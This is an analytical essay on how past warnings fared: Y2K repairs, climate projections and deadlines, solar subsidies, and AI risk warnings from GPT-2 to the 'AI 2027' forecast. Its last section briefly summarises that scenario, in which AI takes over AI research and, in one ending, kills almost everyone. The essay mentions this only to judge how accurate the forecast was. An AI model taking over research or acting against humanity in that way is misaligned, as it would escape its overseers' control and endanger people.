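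Peter de Jager, a young Canadian computer operator, told his manager at IBM in 1977 that the bank system they were running would fail in 2000. Time reports that the manager laughed. In September 1993 de Jager published an article called "Doomsday 2000", which compared the problem to a car crash that the driver can see coming but can't avoid. Even then, most organisations were slow to respond. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) quotes a May 1995 British survey of 535 organisations, in which 70% of computer managers were fully aware of the problem but only 15% of senior managers were, and only 8% of organisations had done a full audit.

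Auditors helped change this. By 1997 most British audit firms had warned clients that they might not approve a company's accounts unless it could show that its essential systems would survive the date change. In February 1998 President Bill Clinton set up a council to coordinate American efforts. A year later the United Nations and the World Bank helped create the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which passed information between more than 170 countries.

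Programmers had two main ways to repair old software. They could expand every year to four digits, which was thorough but meant changing all the stored data and every connected system. Or they could leave the data alone and have the program interpret two-digit years within a fixed range, for example reading 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This method, called windowing, was cheaper, but it only postponed the problem until the end of the chosen window.

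### What earlier repairs would have cost

Nobody seems to have calculated what the whole job would have cost if it had begun in 1971, 1979 or 1993, but price changes give some idea.

In 1971, waiting made financial sense for most firms. Suppose a company expected a $1,000 repair bill in 1999. At 5% real interest, it should have spent no more than about $255 in 1971 to avoid that bill, or about $51 if it thought the program had only a one-in-five chance of still being in use. An economist cited by The New York Review of Books argued that storing years as two digits would have been the right choice in the 1950s even for someone who foresaw every later repair.

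The best time to act was probably around 1980, soon after Bemer's second warning. Storage was becoming cheap, and much of the software that ran in 1999 hadn't yet been written. Requiring four-digit years in all new programs would have cost little, and old programs would gradually have gone out of use. Avoiding the problem was technically possible even earlier. SRI International notes that in 1965 the designers of Multics, an early operating system, gave it a date format that would last long after 2000.

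By the 1990s, starting repairs early no longer guaranteed a lower price. DCRT (1996), a computing division of the US National Institutes of Health, quoted an estimate by the consultants Gartner that a medium-sized company with 8,000 programs would pay $3.6 million to $4.2 million, and urged users not to delay by even a week. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, and experts expected more than $4 by 1998 because programmers would be scarce. Instead the price fell to a few cents, as automated tools became very good at finding and fixing dates. At 5 cents a line, repairing a 500,000-line program would have cost $25,000, compared with at least $500,000 in 1996.

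That doesn't mean everyone should have waited. Early customers paid for the development of those tools, and a bank that postponed its repairs in 1996 was gambling that other customers would fund them.

It was not in any single firm's interest to switch to four-digit years in the 1960s or 1970s. IBM's System/360 computers, introduced in 1964, had room for them. But Honeywell was selling a cheap machine that could run IBM customers' existing programs, two-digit dates included, so IBM made its new computers run the old programs too, and kept its customers. A firm that switched alone would also have had to convert any data it exchanged with others, and the manager who approved the expense would probably have retired before anyone benefited. A common standard could have solved this, but the one the American government chose in 1967 used two-digit years.

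### How much the repairs cost

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem collected most of the estimates below in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). The figure for private spending comes from the Cooperation Center.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| US Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
| US Commerce Department | US government and business | about $100 billion |
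| International Data Corporation | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner | United States | $150–225 billion |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | Private organisations worldwide | $200 billion |
| International Data Corporation | World | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |

The large totals are all rough estimates. Many companies replaced old computers instead of repairing them, and the Commerce Department pointed out that some would have bought the new ones later anyway. Australia's official total was A$12 billion. In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) suspects that this is too high, because the federal government, which was more thorough than most organisations, spent only A$544 million.

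### Failures in tests and after midnight

Tests showed that some unrepaired systems would have failed. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its car plants to 31 December 1999 and let them run past midnight. The security system locked everyone in or out, and the machines that recorded working hours stopped. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear utility ran the same test on a reactor's computers, which shut the reactor down. The British defence ministry found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired.

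Thomas, who describes several of these tests, led Deloitte's international Y2K consulting, so he had an interest in showing that the work was necessary. But his examples include specific faults that engineers found, which are better evidence than general predictions of disaster.

The forecasts were much less accurate for embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and medical devices. In late 1998 experts expected 2 to 3% of them to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests pointed to 0.001%, according to the Senate committee. One estimate put the number of chips in the world at about 50 billion, which would mean 500,000 failures instead of at least a billion. Industrial controllers were riskier than most chips. The food company Kraft tested 832 of them and found that 83 used dates and about three of those had a fault.

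Hundreds of failures occurred after midnight, though most were minor. Slot machines shut down in Delaware, and a customer in New York State got a $91,250 bill for renting a film for 100 years. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, made $50 million in payments a day late. A faulty Y2K repair left the Pentagon unable to process data from some spy satellites for two and a half hours, and it received very little data from them for several days.

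The worst documented harm was in Britain. Nine hospitals used a computer system called PathLAN to estimate the risk that a pregnant woman's baby had Down's syndrome, a risk that rises with her age. From January 2000 the system miscalculated the women's dates of birth. More than 150 women received wrong results, and staff told some of them who were at high risk that they needed no further tests. Nobody noticed the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire saw an unusual number of babies born with the condition.

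Lists of failures should be read with some caution. Thomas includes 15 reactor shutdowns in several countries, while the Senate committee's list of American incidents has only minor glitches in non-safety systems at seven nuclear plants. The committee admitted that it couldn't verify every incident or be sure that the date had caused each one.

### The places that did little

Quiggin, who had argued in 1999 that the danger was exaggerated, compares the countries and organisations that spent heavily with those that didn't. Australia, Britain and the United States made enormous efforts. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and much of eastern Europe did almost nothing. Many small businesses and schools didn't prepare. In November 1999 a British Y2K taskforce advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany around the new year. These places had about as little trouble as everyone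 else, though they should have suffered badly if unrepaired computers had been as dangerous as people feared.

Quiggin concludes that most of the money was wasted. He would have repaired in advance only the systems that had to run without interruption, and mended the rest if they broke, a policy called "fix on failure".

He also thinks the evidence was clear by mid-1999. Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would come during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. No critical system had failed so far, so by that ratio none would fail in 2000. This argument is weaker than the comparison between countries. Many systems already handling dates in 2000 had been repaired, and Gartner expected failures of embedded chips to cluster at midnight, so a quiet 1999 was poor evidence about them.

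Defenders of the repairs reply that the places that did little depended less on computers. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that countries with older machines should have had more trouble, because the fault was most common in old software.

Italy did spend money on the problem, though. Thomas quotes Cooperation Center figures that put its 1999 spending at $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. The number of lines is a rough measure of how computerised a country was. This gap is much smaller than critics suggest, but the real one was probably wider, because the figures leave out earlier years, when Americans had already done a great deal of work. The firm that estimated American spending at $34 billion for 1999 put the total at $134 billion.

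Late starters also benefited from other people's work. When a supplier corrected its software for American customers, Italians could install the same version, and by 1999 they could also use cheap repair tools. Quiggin asks why Australia didn't wait and do the same. Perhaps it could have, but waiting works only if some other country does the work first.

The Senate committee's next explanation is that many organisations switched to manual operation or had extra staff ready to fix faults quickly. This partly supports Quiggin, because "fix on failure" relies on quick repairs. The American president's Y2K council, quoted in Quiggin's article, reported that over 70% of companies had experienced Y2K faults before the new year, and that the public had noticed almost none of them.

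Some failures also went unreported. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Australia and Britain, had reported no incidents on an official website, although reliable news services had described incidents there. In Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, the committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, says that people overseas were embarrassed and kept quiet. Nobody could have hidden a national blackout, so unreported failures don't justify the most alarming forecasts. But a serious fault can go unnoticed for months even when nobody is trying to hide it, as happened with the Down's syndrome tests.

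The comparison makes a strong case that people spent too much on embedded chips and in small firms. Suppose it cost $10 to check a chip. At the forecast failure rate of 2%, finding each faulty chip would cost $500, but at 0.001% it would cost $1 million. That might be worth paying in a nuclear plant, but it made no sense for office microwave ovens. In *Y2K*, a post written 25 years later, Quiggin recalls being told to check them.

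We can learn much less from the comparison about large banks, insurers and benefit offices. They depended on date calculations, and nearly all of them in rich countries repaired their main systems, so there is no similar unrepaired group to compare them with. Quiggin says that Italy's repairs concentrated on critical systems, much as he recommends. He and the defenders disagree mainly about less critical systems, which may have accounted for most of the spending, but nobody has published a breakdown.

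Researchers could have gathered better evidence by copying a random sample of unrepaired programs, setting the clocks forward and estimating the cost of each failure. No such study seems to exist. The Australian government's final report ran to 17 pages and didn't compare costs with benefits. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin could find almost no peer-reviewed research on whether the repairs had been worthwhile.

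### Who paid for exaggerating

Officials and managers had little to lose by overstating the danger. A manager who skipped repairs risked blame and lawsuits if anything broke, whereas one who spent too much could say the repairs had worked. Quiggin says the sceptics got no credit for being right. Stuart Umpleby reports that the manager of a large British project privately expected small effects but didn't tell his superiors, because he needed their support to get the work done.

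The alarm itself caused some harm. Some people stockpiled goods, and at least one bank ran out of cash and closed for a day. Australian Treasury officials had advised that the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*.

It is much harder to say whether the episode made people trust experts less. Answering that would take polls with the same questions about trust in computer experts from before and after the new year, and there seem to be none. The existing evidence is about how people have used the story in arguments. Quiggin (2009), in *An echo of Y2K*, noticed that climate sceptics mostly went along with the Y2K warnings until 2000, then within weeks began citing them as a false scare. Thomas likewise complains that people use Y2K as a reason to ignore expert warnings about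 climate change. But those sceptics already rejected climate warnings, so their use of the story doesn't show that it changed anyone's mind.

The people closest to the repairs had also become more optimistic before 2000 began. From September 1999, the International Y2K Cooperation Center predicted few, if any, serious disruptions. Many experts had dropped their forecasts of collapse or never made any, so people who remember only those forecasts misjudge them.

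A natural test of whether Y2K weakened later computer warnings will come in 2038. Many systems store time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, in a format that can't hold a number above 2,147,483,647. The count will reach that limit on 19 January 2038, and a second later it will turn negative and the date will jump back to 1901. In 2000 the Senate committee expected this to cause few problems, partly because Y2K had made programmers more aware of dates. One programmer who replied to Quiggin's later post was already converting devices to a larger format. Nobody seems to have measured how many others are doing so, or whether what happened in 2000 has made managers less willing to pay for it.

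## Climate change, dated predictions and early spending

Unlike the year 2000 problem, which was over within weeks of a date everybody knew, climate change builds up over decades. Thermometers record it every year, and public forecasts go back far enough that we can compare them with what happened. Projections from climate models have been much more accurate than the dated claims that politicians and campaigners based on them.

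### How the climate models did

On 23 June 1988 James Hansen of NASA told a US Senate committee that he was 99% confident that recent warming was a real trend and not chance. He also presented a climate model's projections for three emissions scenarios. Emissions grew quickly in Scenario A, and governments cut them drastically in Scenario C. Scenario B, which Hansen and his co-authors thought "perhaps the most plausible", lay in between.

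Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, found that Scenario B overestimated the warming up to 2017 by about 54%. A projection can be too high because the modeller expects too much pollution or because the model responds too strongly to it. The combined push of greenhouse gases and other pollutants on temperature is called "forcing". It grew 27% faster in Scenario B than in reality, mainly because Hansen expected more methane and more CFCs and similar gases. Governments had meanwhile restricted CFCs to save the ozone layer, so part of his error came from people heeding another warning. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model also seems to have warmed about a fifth too much for a given forcing, which is within the margin of error.

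Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. Ten matched the observed warming, four were too high and three were too low. Once they corrected for wrong guesses about forcing, 14 matched.

This count is a little generous. A projection "matched" if the margin of error around the difference included zero, and margins are wide over short periods, so short projections could match more easily. Some of the 1970s models were also right partly by luck. They ignored the time oceans take to warm, which made their projected warming too fast, and left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made it too slow. One of the four researchers, Gavin Schmidt, was director of the NASA institute that Hansen used to run. But the errors went in both directions, so the record isn't evidence that modellers were habitually alarmist.

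The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no warming. The average score was 0.69. Scenario B, which critics cite as a failure, scored 0.48, meaning its error was about half that of a no-warming forecast.

### An Arctic without summer ice

In September 2007 Arctic sea ice shrank to its smallest extent on record at the time. That December Al Gore, the former US vice president, cited two studies when he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize. One forecast that the summer ice would vanish in under 22 years, and the other "in as little as 7 years". The second forecast came from Wieslaw Maslowski of the US Naval Postgraduate School.

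Gavin Schmidt (2025), in *But you said the ice was going to disappear in 10 years!*, explains that Maslowski got the date by drawing a straight line through his advanced ice model's past ice volumes and extending it to zero, not by using the model's physics. Peter Wadhams of Cambridge University later extended a curve in the same way and got 2015. At a Royal Society meeting in 2014, Schmidt asked whether this extrapolation had any physical basis, and the answer was no.

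Gore reported the studies accurately in 2007, but he later became less careful. According to Snopes, a video from 2008 shows him saying that the entire north polar ice cap might be gone in five years, without mentioning summer. In Copenhagen in 2009, he said Maslowski's work showed a 75% chance of ice-free summers within five to seven years. Maslowski told *The Times* that he would never try to estimate a likelihood so exactly. Gore's office replied that the number was a "ballpark figure" from an old conversation.

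Most specialists expected the ice to last much longer. Carbon Brief quoted Mark Serreze, of the US National Snow and Ice Data Center (NSIDC), who thought the summer ice might disappear as early as 2030. The models that best matched recent losses projected its loss around 2050, and the average across all models was around 2100. Wadhams kept moving his date. In 2016 he expected the central Arctic to be ice-free within two years (Climate Lab Book, 2016).

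Scientists usually count the Arctic as ice-free when less than 1 million square kilometres of ice remain. The 2026 minimum was 4.60 million, which ties for tenth lowest according to NSIDC's *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026). The 20 lowest minimums all came in the last 20 years. Thoman (2026), in *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum*, estimates that the typical minimum is now 34% below its early 1980s average, but finds no significant trend since 2007. Maslowski and Wadhams had mistaken a few exceptional years for the long-term rate.

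The general warning that summer ice is disappearing may still prove right but early. The predicted dates of 2013 and 2015 were simply wrong, because the method behind them would have been unsound even if the ice had melted by then.

Opponents of climate policy made good use of the episode. The claim spread most widely in 2014 and 2015, when Gore's dates arrived and there was more ice than in the years just before. By then the claim had become a prediction that both polar ice caps would melt completely. Fox News joked about the forecasts, although Schmidt says that nearly everyone in the field had doubted them from the start and that some scientists won bets against them.

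Careful forecasts may attract less attention. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, found that forecasts of climate catastrophe had a smaller online presence if they mentioned uncertainty, and that scientists mentioned it far more often than non-scientists did. The public therefore probably hears too much from the forecasters who are most likely to damage the credibility of the rest.

### "Twelve years"

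In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, reported that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels between 2030 and 2052 at the current rate. A reasonable chance of staying below 1.5°C, it said, would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. Because 2030 was 12 years away, journalists wrote that the world had 12 years to prevent a catastrophe.

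In January 2019 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a newly elected Democratic congresswoman, said the world would "end in 12 years if we don't address climate change". Journalists on the right mocked the remark, and CNN (2019) judged that it had given the other side material for attacks. Other Democrats repeated it. The Washington Times (2019) reported that in May she complained that Republicans were taking dry humour literally.

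Myles Allen, the IPCC author responsible for the relevant part of the report, gave a best estimate of about 2040 for warming to reach 1.5°C, with 2030 within the range of uncertainty, in *Why protesters should be wary of ‘12 years to climate breakdown’ rhetoric* (2019). He pointed out that another quarter of a degree would not feel like Armageddon to most of the teenagers then on climate strike, and asked what they would think when 2030 came. The other common reading, that the world had 12 years to act, was also misleading, because halving emissions by 2030 meant starting immediately.

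The IPCC's statements have held up well so far. The World Meteorological Organization put 2024 at about 1.55°C of warming, the first calendar year above 1.5°C, though the IPCC's threshold refers to an average over decades. Emissions have not fallen, and carbon dioxide from fossil fuels reached a record of about 38 billion tonnes in 2025. The world may well pass 1.5°C near the early end of the IPCC's range, but in 2031 many people will remember only the failed prediction that the world would have ended by then.

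### Do deadlines help?

Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, argue that a deadline can undermine the science when the expected disaster doesn't come, because most climate damage is gradual or intermittent. They also expect governments to find ways to extend the deadline. A government could let temperatures exceed the limit and promise to bring them down later, or it could reflect sunlight into space, which would cool the planet quickly without removing carbon dioxide. They worry too that talk of an emergency could serve as an excuse for authoritarian rule, and that deadlines mainly motivate people who are already concerned.

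They concede that the countdown may have increased people's sense of urgency, and some experimental evidence supports this. University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action* describes an experiment with more than 1,000 people. Those who read a news article with the 12-year message saw climate change as a bigger threat and were more willing to make it a government priority. They also felt more able to do something about it, whereas critics had predicted despair. But an article refuting the deadline increased that feeling too, so people may not need a false deadline to feel capable.

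Ozlem Tetik and David Faro studied how the wording of a prediction's date affects how urgent it feels. King's College London's *Is that the time?* (2026) reports that people found "water shortages within 20 years" more urgent than "water shortages by 2046" and engaged with it more. Their evidence includes eight online experiments and one field experiment, according to London Business School. However, Scimex's *The urgency of the climate crisis is not convincing us* describes research in which stressing urgency was not enough to win support for climate policies.

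These studies can't settle the argument, because they measure how people react to a deadline that is still ahead, while Asayama and colleagues are worried about what happens after it passes.

Setting a date for action is safer for an adviser than predicting a date for disaster. If an adviser says that emissions must halve by 2030 to give a good chance of meeting a target, and emissions don't halve, a 2030 without disaster doesn't refute the advice, though the advice can still become embarrassing to repeat. In 2017 seven prominent climate figures wrote in *Nature* that the world had three years to safeguard the climate, and that the Paris temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions didn't start falling by 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) noted that the three years had run out with essential targets unmet, and asked what should come next.

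People may not notice most missed deadlines. In 2022 the IPCC reported that emissions had to peak by 2025 to keep a realistic chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The Tyndall Centre reports that in autumn 2023 John Kenny and Lucas Geese asked 100 British members of parliament when emissions had to peak, offering six options from 2025 to 2050 in steps of five years. Fewer than 15% chose correctly, slightly worse than random guessing. Missing a deadline that legislators haven't heard of won't damage scientists' credibility much, but such a deadline won't spur anyone to act either.

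### Public concern after the missed dates

American polls show no sign that failed predictions badly damaged public concern about the climate. Gallup found that the share of adults who worry "a great deal" about global warming fell to 25% in 2011, before the Arctic dates arrived. It was 45% in 2017, just after they had passed, and 44% in March 2026, close to the record of 46%. The share who think the news exaggerates the problem dropped from 41% in 2025 to 32% in 2026, the lowest since 2006, according to Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (2026).

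Republicans, by contrast, became less worried. An average of 15% worried a great deal about climate change between 2009 and 2016, and 11% have since 2017, with only 6% in 2026. Failed predictions may have contributed, but Republican politicians were also attacking climate policy throughout this period, and nobody has separated the two effects. Researchers could use the 2030 deadline to do so if they start surveying people's trust in climate scientists now.

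Americans are also growing more pessimistic. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 62% of Americans said countries would not avoid the worst effects of climate change, up nine points. Among Democrats, 69% said so, up 18 points in four years. The reversal of American climate policy under President Trump is a more obvious cause than fatigue from repeated deadlines, though fatigue might have contributed.

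### Whether to cut emissions now or later

Economists also argued about when to cut emissions. In *Economic and environmental choices in the stabilization of atmospheric CO2 concentrations*, Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996) looked for the cheapest way to keep carbon dioxide in the air below a fixed limit. They concluded that emissions could keep growing for some years and then fall more steeply.

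They had several reasons. Money invested now grows, so paying for a later emissions cut requires setting aside less money today. Power stations and factories last for decades, and replacing them when they wear out is cheaper than scrapping them early. Clean technology should improve in the meantime. Oceans and forests also have more time to absorb carbon dioxide emitted earlier. The three did not recommend doing nothing, since someone still had to develop the technology.

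Later science removed most of the last advantage. Peak warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide emitted, almost regardless of when, so delaying cuts means making faster ones later. Suppose the world can emit another 1,000 billion tonnes and currently emits 40 billion a year. If emissions start falling steadily today, they can take 50 years to reach zero. If they stay at the current rate for ten years first, the decline can take only 30 years. After twenty years at that rate, it can take only 10, much less than the life of a coal power station.

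Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, drew the opposite lesson from long-lived equipment. Nobody knew how strict the limit would have to be, and if it turned out to be strict, a country that had kept building coal plants would have to close them early at great expense. Tong and colleagues (2019) later estimated that existing power stations, factories and vehicles would emit about 658 billion tonnes of CO2 over their normal lives, more than the world could then emit and still expect to stay under 1.5°C. Both sides could have agreed to leave old plants running for now but stop building new ones like them.

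The harder disagreement was about how clean energy gets cheaper. If it gets cheaper through laboratory research, it makes sense to fund the research and wait. But if it gets cheaper because firms make and sell a lot of it, somebody has to buy it while it is still expensive. Goulder and Mathai (2000), in *Optimal CO2 abatement in the presence of induced technological change*, found that cost reductions from research favour delaying some emissions cuts, but that learning from production could favour either earlier or later cuts.

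### Germany's solar subsidies

Solar panels are the best test of this second possibility. Their price has fallen by about 20% each time the total number ever made has doubled, which adds up to almost 90% over ten doublings. Cheaper panels also sell better, so the pattern doesn't prove that production causes the fall.

In 2000 a German law guaranteed anyone who installed solar panels 20 years of payments at about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, many times the wholesale price of electricity. Although Germany is not a sunny country, it had over 40% of the world's solar capacity by the end of 2010.

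Electricity consumers paid for it through a surcharge, which also covered wind and biomass. The surcharge peaked in 2017 at 6.88 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about €240 a year before tax for a household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours. Large industrial users were mostly exempt. Frondel, Ritter and colleagues (2010), in *Economic impacts from the promotion of renewable energies*, estimated that panels installed between 2000 and 2010 would cost consumers €53 billion more than ordinary electricity. The panels were a very expensive way to cut German emissions. The paper calculated that avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide with panels installed in 2008 cost €716, when a permit to emit a tonne cost about €13 in the European market.

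But panel prices fell from around $5 a watt in 2000 to about 40 cents in 2019. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) traced the 97% fall in module costs between 1980 and 2012 to changes such as thinner silicon, more efficient cells and bigger factories. They attributed about 60% of the fall to policies that enlarged the market, which led companies to do research and build on a larger scale. That figure covers every country's policies, including Japan's and America's, and there is no good estimate of Germany's share.

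We can at least estimate how large that share would have to be. Other countries installed about 690 gigawatts of solar panels between 2011 and 2020. To save those buyers €53 billion, German demand would need to have lowered the cost of panels by about 8 euro cents a watt, or roughly 15 to 20% of their price. Germany also installed almost as much in 2011 and 2012 as in all the years before, so the full bill was higher. If it was twice as high, the required saving is about 30%. A saving of that size seems plausible but hardly certain, and this estimate leaves out the value of the emissions avoided.

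Most of the benefit went abroad. Chinese manufacturers grew by selling to Germany, then undercut their German rivals. Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency in 2012. Within Germany, homeowners and farmers with panels on their roofs collected payments that tenants helped fund. Countries that waited could buy cheap panels without having paid for the earlier, expensive ones, much as organizations that started late on the year 2000 problem used repair tools that earlier customers had funded.

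Buying early made sense, but Germany could also have got the same result for less money. Between about 2004 and 2008, demand outran the supply of purified silicon and panel prices stopped falling, so some of the subsidy went to silicon producers. Prices then dropped quickly, but the government was slow to lower the guaranteed payments, so in 2011 it was still paying 2008 prices for panels.

### America's synthetic fuels

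In 1980, after two oil crises, the US Congress set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help companies make oil and gas from coal and shale. It had an initial $20 billion and a target of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987. The plan assumed that oil prices would keep rising, but they fell from over $35 a barrel in 1981 to under $15 in 1986. Congress shut the corporation down that year, after it had backed only a handful of projects and fallen far short of its target.

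The Cool Water plant in California showed that a power station could turn coal into gas and burn it fairly cleanly. Engineers used the results in a few later plants, but no cheap industry followed.

The size of the equipment probably explains part of the contrast with solar. A synthetic fuel plant could cost billions of dollars, so a programme that built ten would have had ten chances to learn. A gigawatt of solar capacity takes about five million panels of 200 watts each. *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonization* (Wilson et al., 2020) found that technologies made in small units tend to get cheaper faster. Synthetic fuels were also useful only if the forecast of expensive oil came true, whereas solar panels already had buyers in places without a power grid and became useful to more people as their price fell.

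### Why slow dangers forgive early warnings

When someone warns of a gradual danger, people can see that the warning was partly right even if the forecast was wrong. Hansen's Scenario B overestimated warming by 54%, but the world had visibly warmed. The Arctic forecasts failed, but a third of the ice had still disappeared. Someone who warns of a pandemic or a war has no similar evidence to show in a year when neither happens.

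Measurement also helps people correct their plans. Governments can slow emissions cuts if the world warms more slowly than expected, and speed them up if it warms faster. With a sudden danger, people may have no clear measurement to act on until the disaster happens.

This forgiveness has limits, because parts of the climate system, such as the ice sheets, may pass points after which they can't recover for centuries, and steady temperature readings won't necessarily show when this happens. It is also easy to delay action on a slow danger, since no single year stands out as the time to act. Axios' *Climate scientists refute 12-year deadline to curb global warming* (2019) quotes the NASA scientist Kate Marvel describing climate change as "a slope we slide down" and not a cliff.

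When harm builds gradually, as it does with climate change, early spending brings benefits immediately. A solar panel that a German farmer installed in 2005 cut emissions that summer and every summer since, regardless of when the worst damage comes. By contrast, a mask that the French government bought the same year was useful only if a pandemic came before it expired.

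## The record of AI risk warnings since 2019

Anyone can check a climate forecast against temperature records, but nothing similar measures the danger from AI, and the best-known early warnings gave no date. Critics say the people who issued them have repeatedly raised false alarms. Whether that is fair depends on what each warning claimed. Issuing the warnings has hurt these people only if audiences stopped listening to them.

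### The model OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It could write several plausible paragraphs on a topic. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" as the reason for not publishing the full model. The company feared that people would use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abuse and spam. It called withholding the model an experiment and said it wasn't sure this was the right decision. The announcement doesn't call GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", though people often attribute that phrase to OpenAI.

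The first version of GPT-2 that OpenAI published was 8% of the size of the full model, according to MIT Technology Review. Academic language specialists were mostly unimpressed. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was holding it back for publicity.

OpenAI published larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and released the full model in November 2019. It had found by then that people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for a version half the size, so withholding the full model was achieving little. Outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". It expected misuse to become more likely as models became more reliable and coherent.

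This warning was close to a false alarm about GPT-2 itself, but it was right, if early, about where the technology was heading. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (October 2026) reports that researchers found 220 videos in the US midterm campaign made at least partly with AI, and that more than 70% of them didn't disclose it. The videos included a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate.

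OpenAI suffered very little for warning about GPT-2 too early. It withheld the full model for nine months, faced some ridicule, and launched ChatGPT three years later. But people still cite GPT-2 when they accuse the field of raising false alarms.

### The two statements of 2023

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", without saying when that might happen or how likely it was. It has 31,810 signatures, but no major laboratory paused.

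Laboratories have since trained many systems more powerful than GPT-4 without causing a catastrophe. That doesn't refute the letter, which said developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". Like the doctor in Scott Alexander's drug example, the letter warned that the effects were unknown. But given the record of later systems, GPT-4 now looks like the wrong place to stop, and a six-month pause would have ended in autumn 2023, well before AI systems began to cause the kind of trouble its signers feared.

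The second statement, on 30 May 2023, was a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" and comparing that risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern AI, and Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who run OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement gave no date or probability, so no outcome can prove it wrong, and a year without an AI catastrophe is almost no evidence about whether it was right.

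In 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a third statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The statement has 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter, but the count is weak evidence of what everyone else thought.

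### *AI 2027* and its moving dates

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, made predictions that could fail. They published a detailed scenario in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. In one of the two endings it kills almost everyone. They called it one of many possible futures, but filled it with figures that people could check. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. (The AI Futures Project is the group behind the scenario.)

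Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to about 75%. They had expected the best score on a software engineering test to reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted. They graded their own predictions, and the overall estimate depends on how they weighted them, but anyone can check the individual results.

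At 65% of the predicted pace, they calculated, the events of 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By the same arithmetic, the range at 75% would be roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. If the pace held, the scenario would be about a year early. That is a small error for this kind of forecast, but a large one here because the scenario's title names a year.

The team had never been confident about 2027. It was their single most likely year, but they thought AI would more likely arrive after it than by then. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 50% chance of arriving:

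| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| End of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland's date moved 29 years closer between 2021 and April 2025, then about four years further away. Newspapers covered the shift to later dates. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The AI Futures Project complained that such articles implied it had been confident about 2027, and that several had compared the most likely year from its old forecast with a different kind of figure from its new model. A co-author of the scenario later conceded that the team should have made its uncertainty clearer, or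 rewritten the story with later dates once Kokotajlo's forecast had moved to 2028.

The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace all of a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt somewhat more confident in them.

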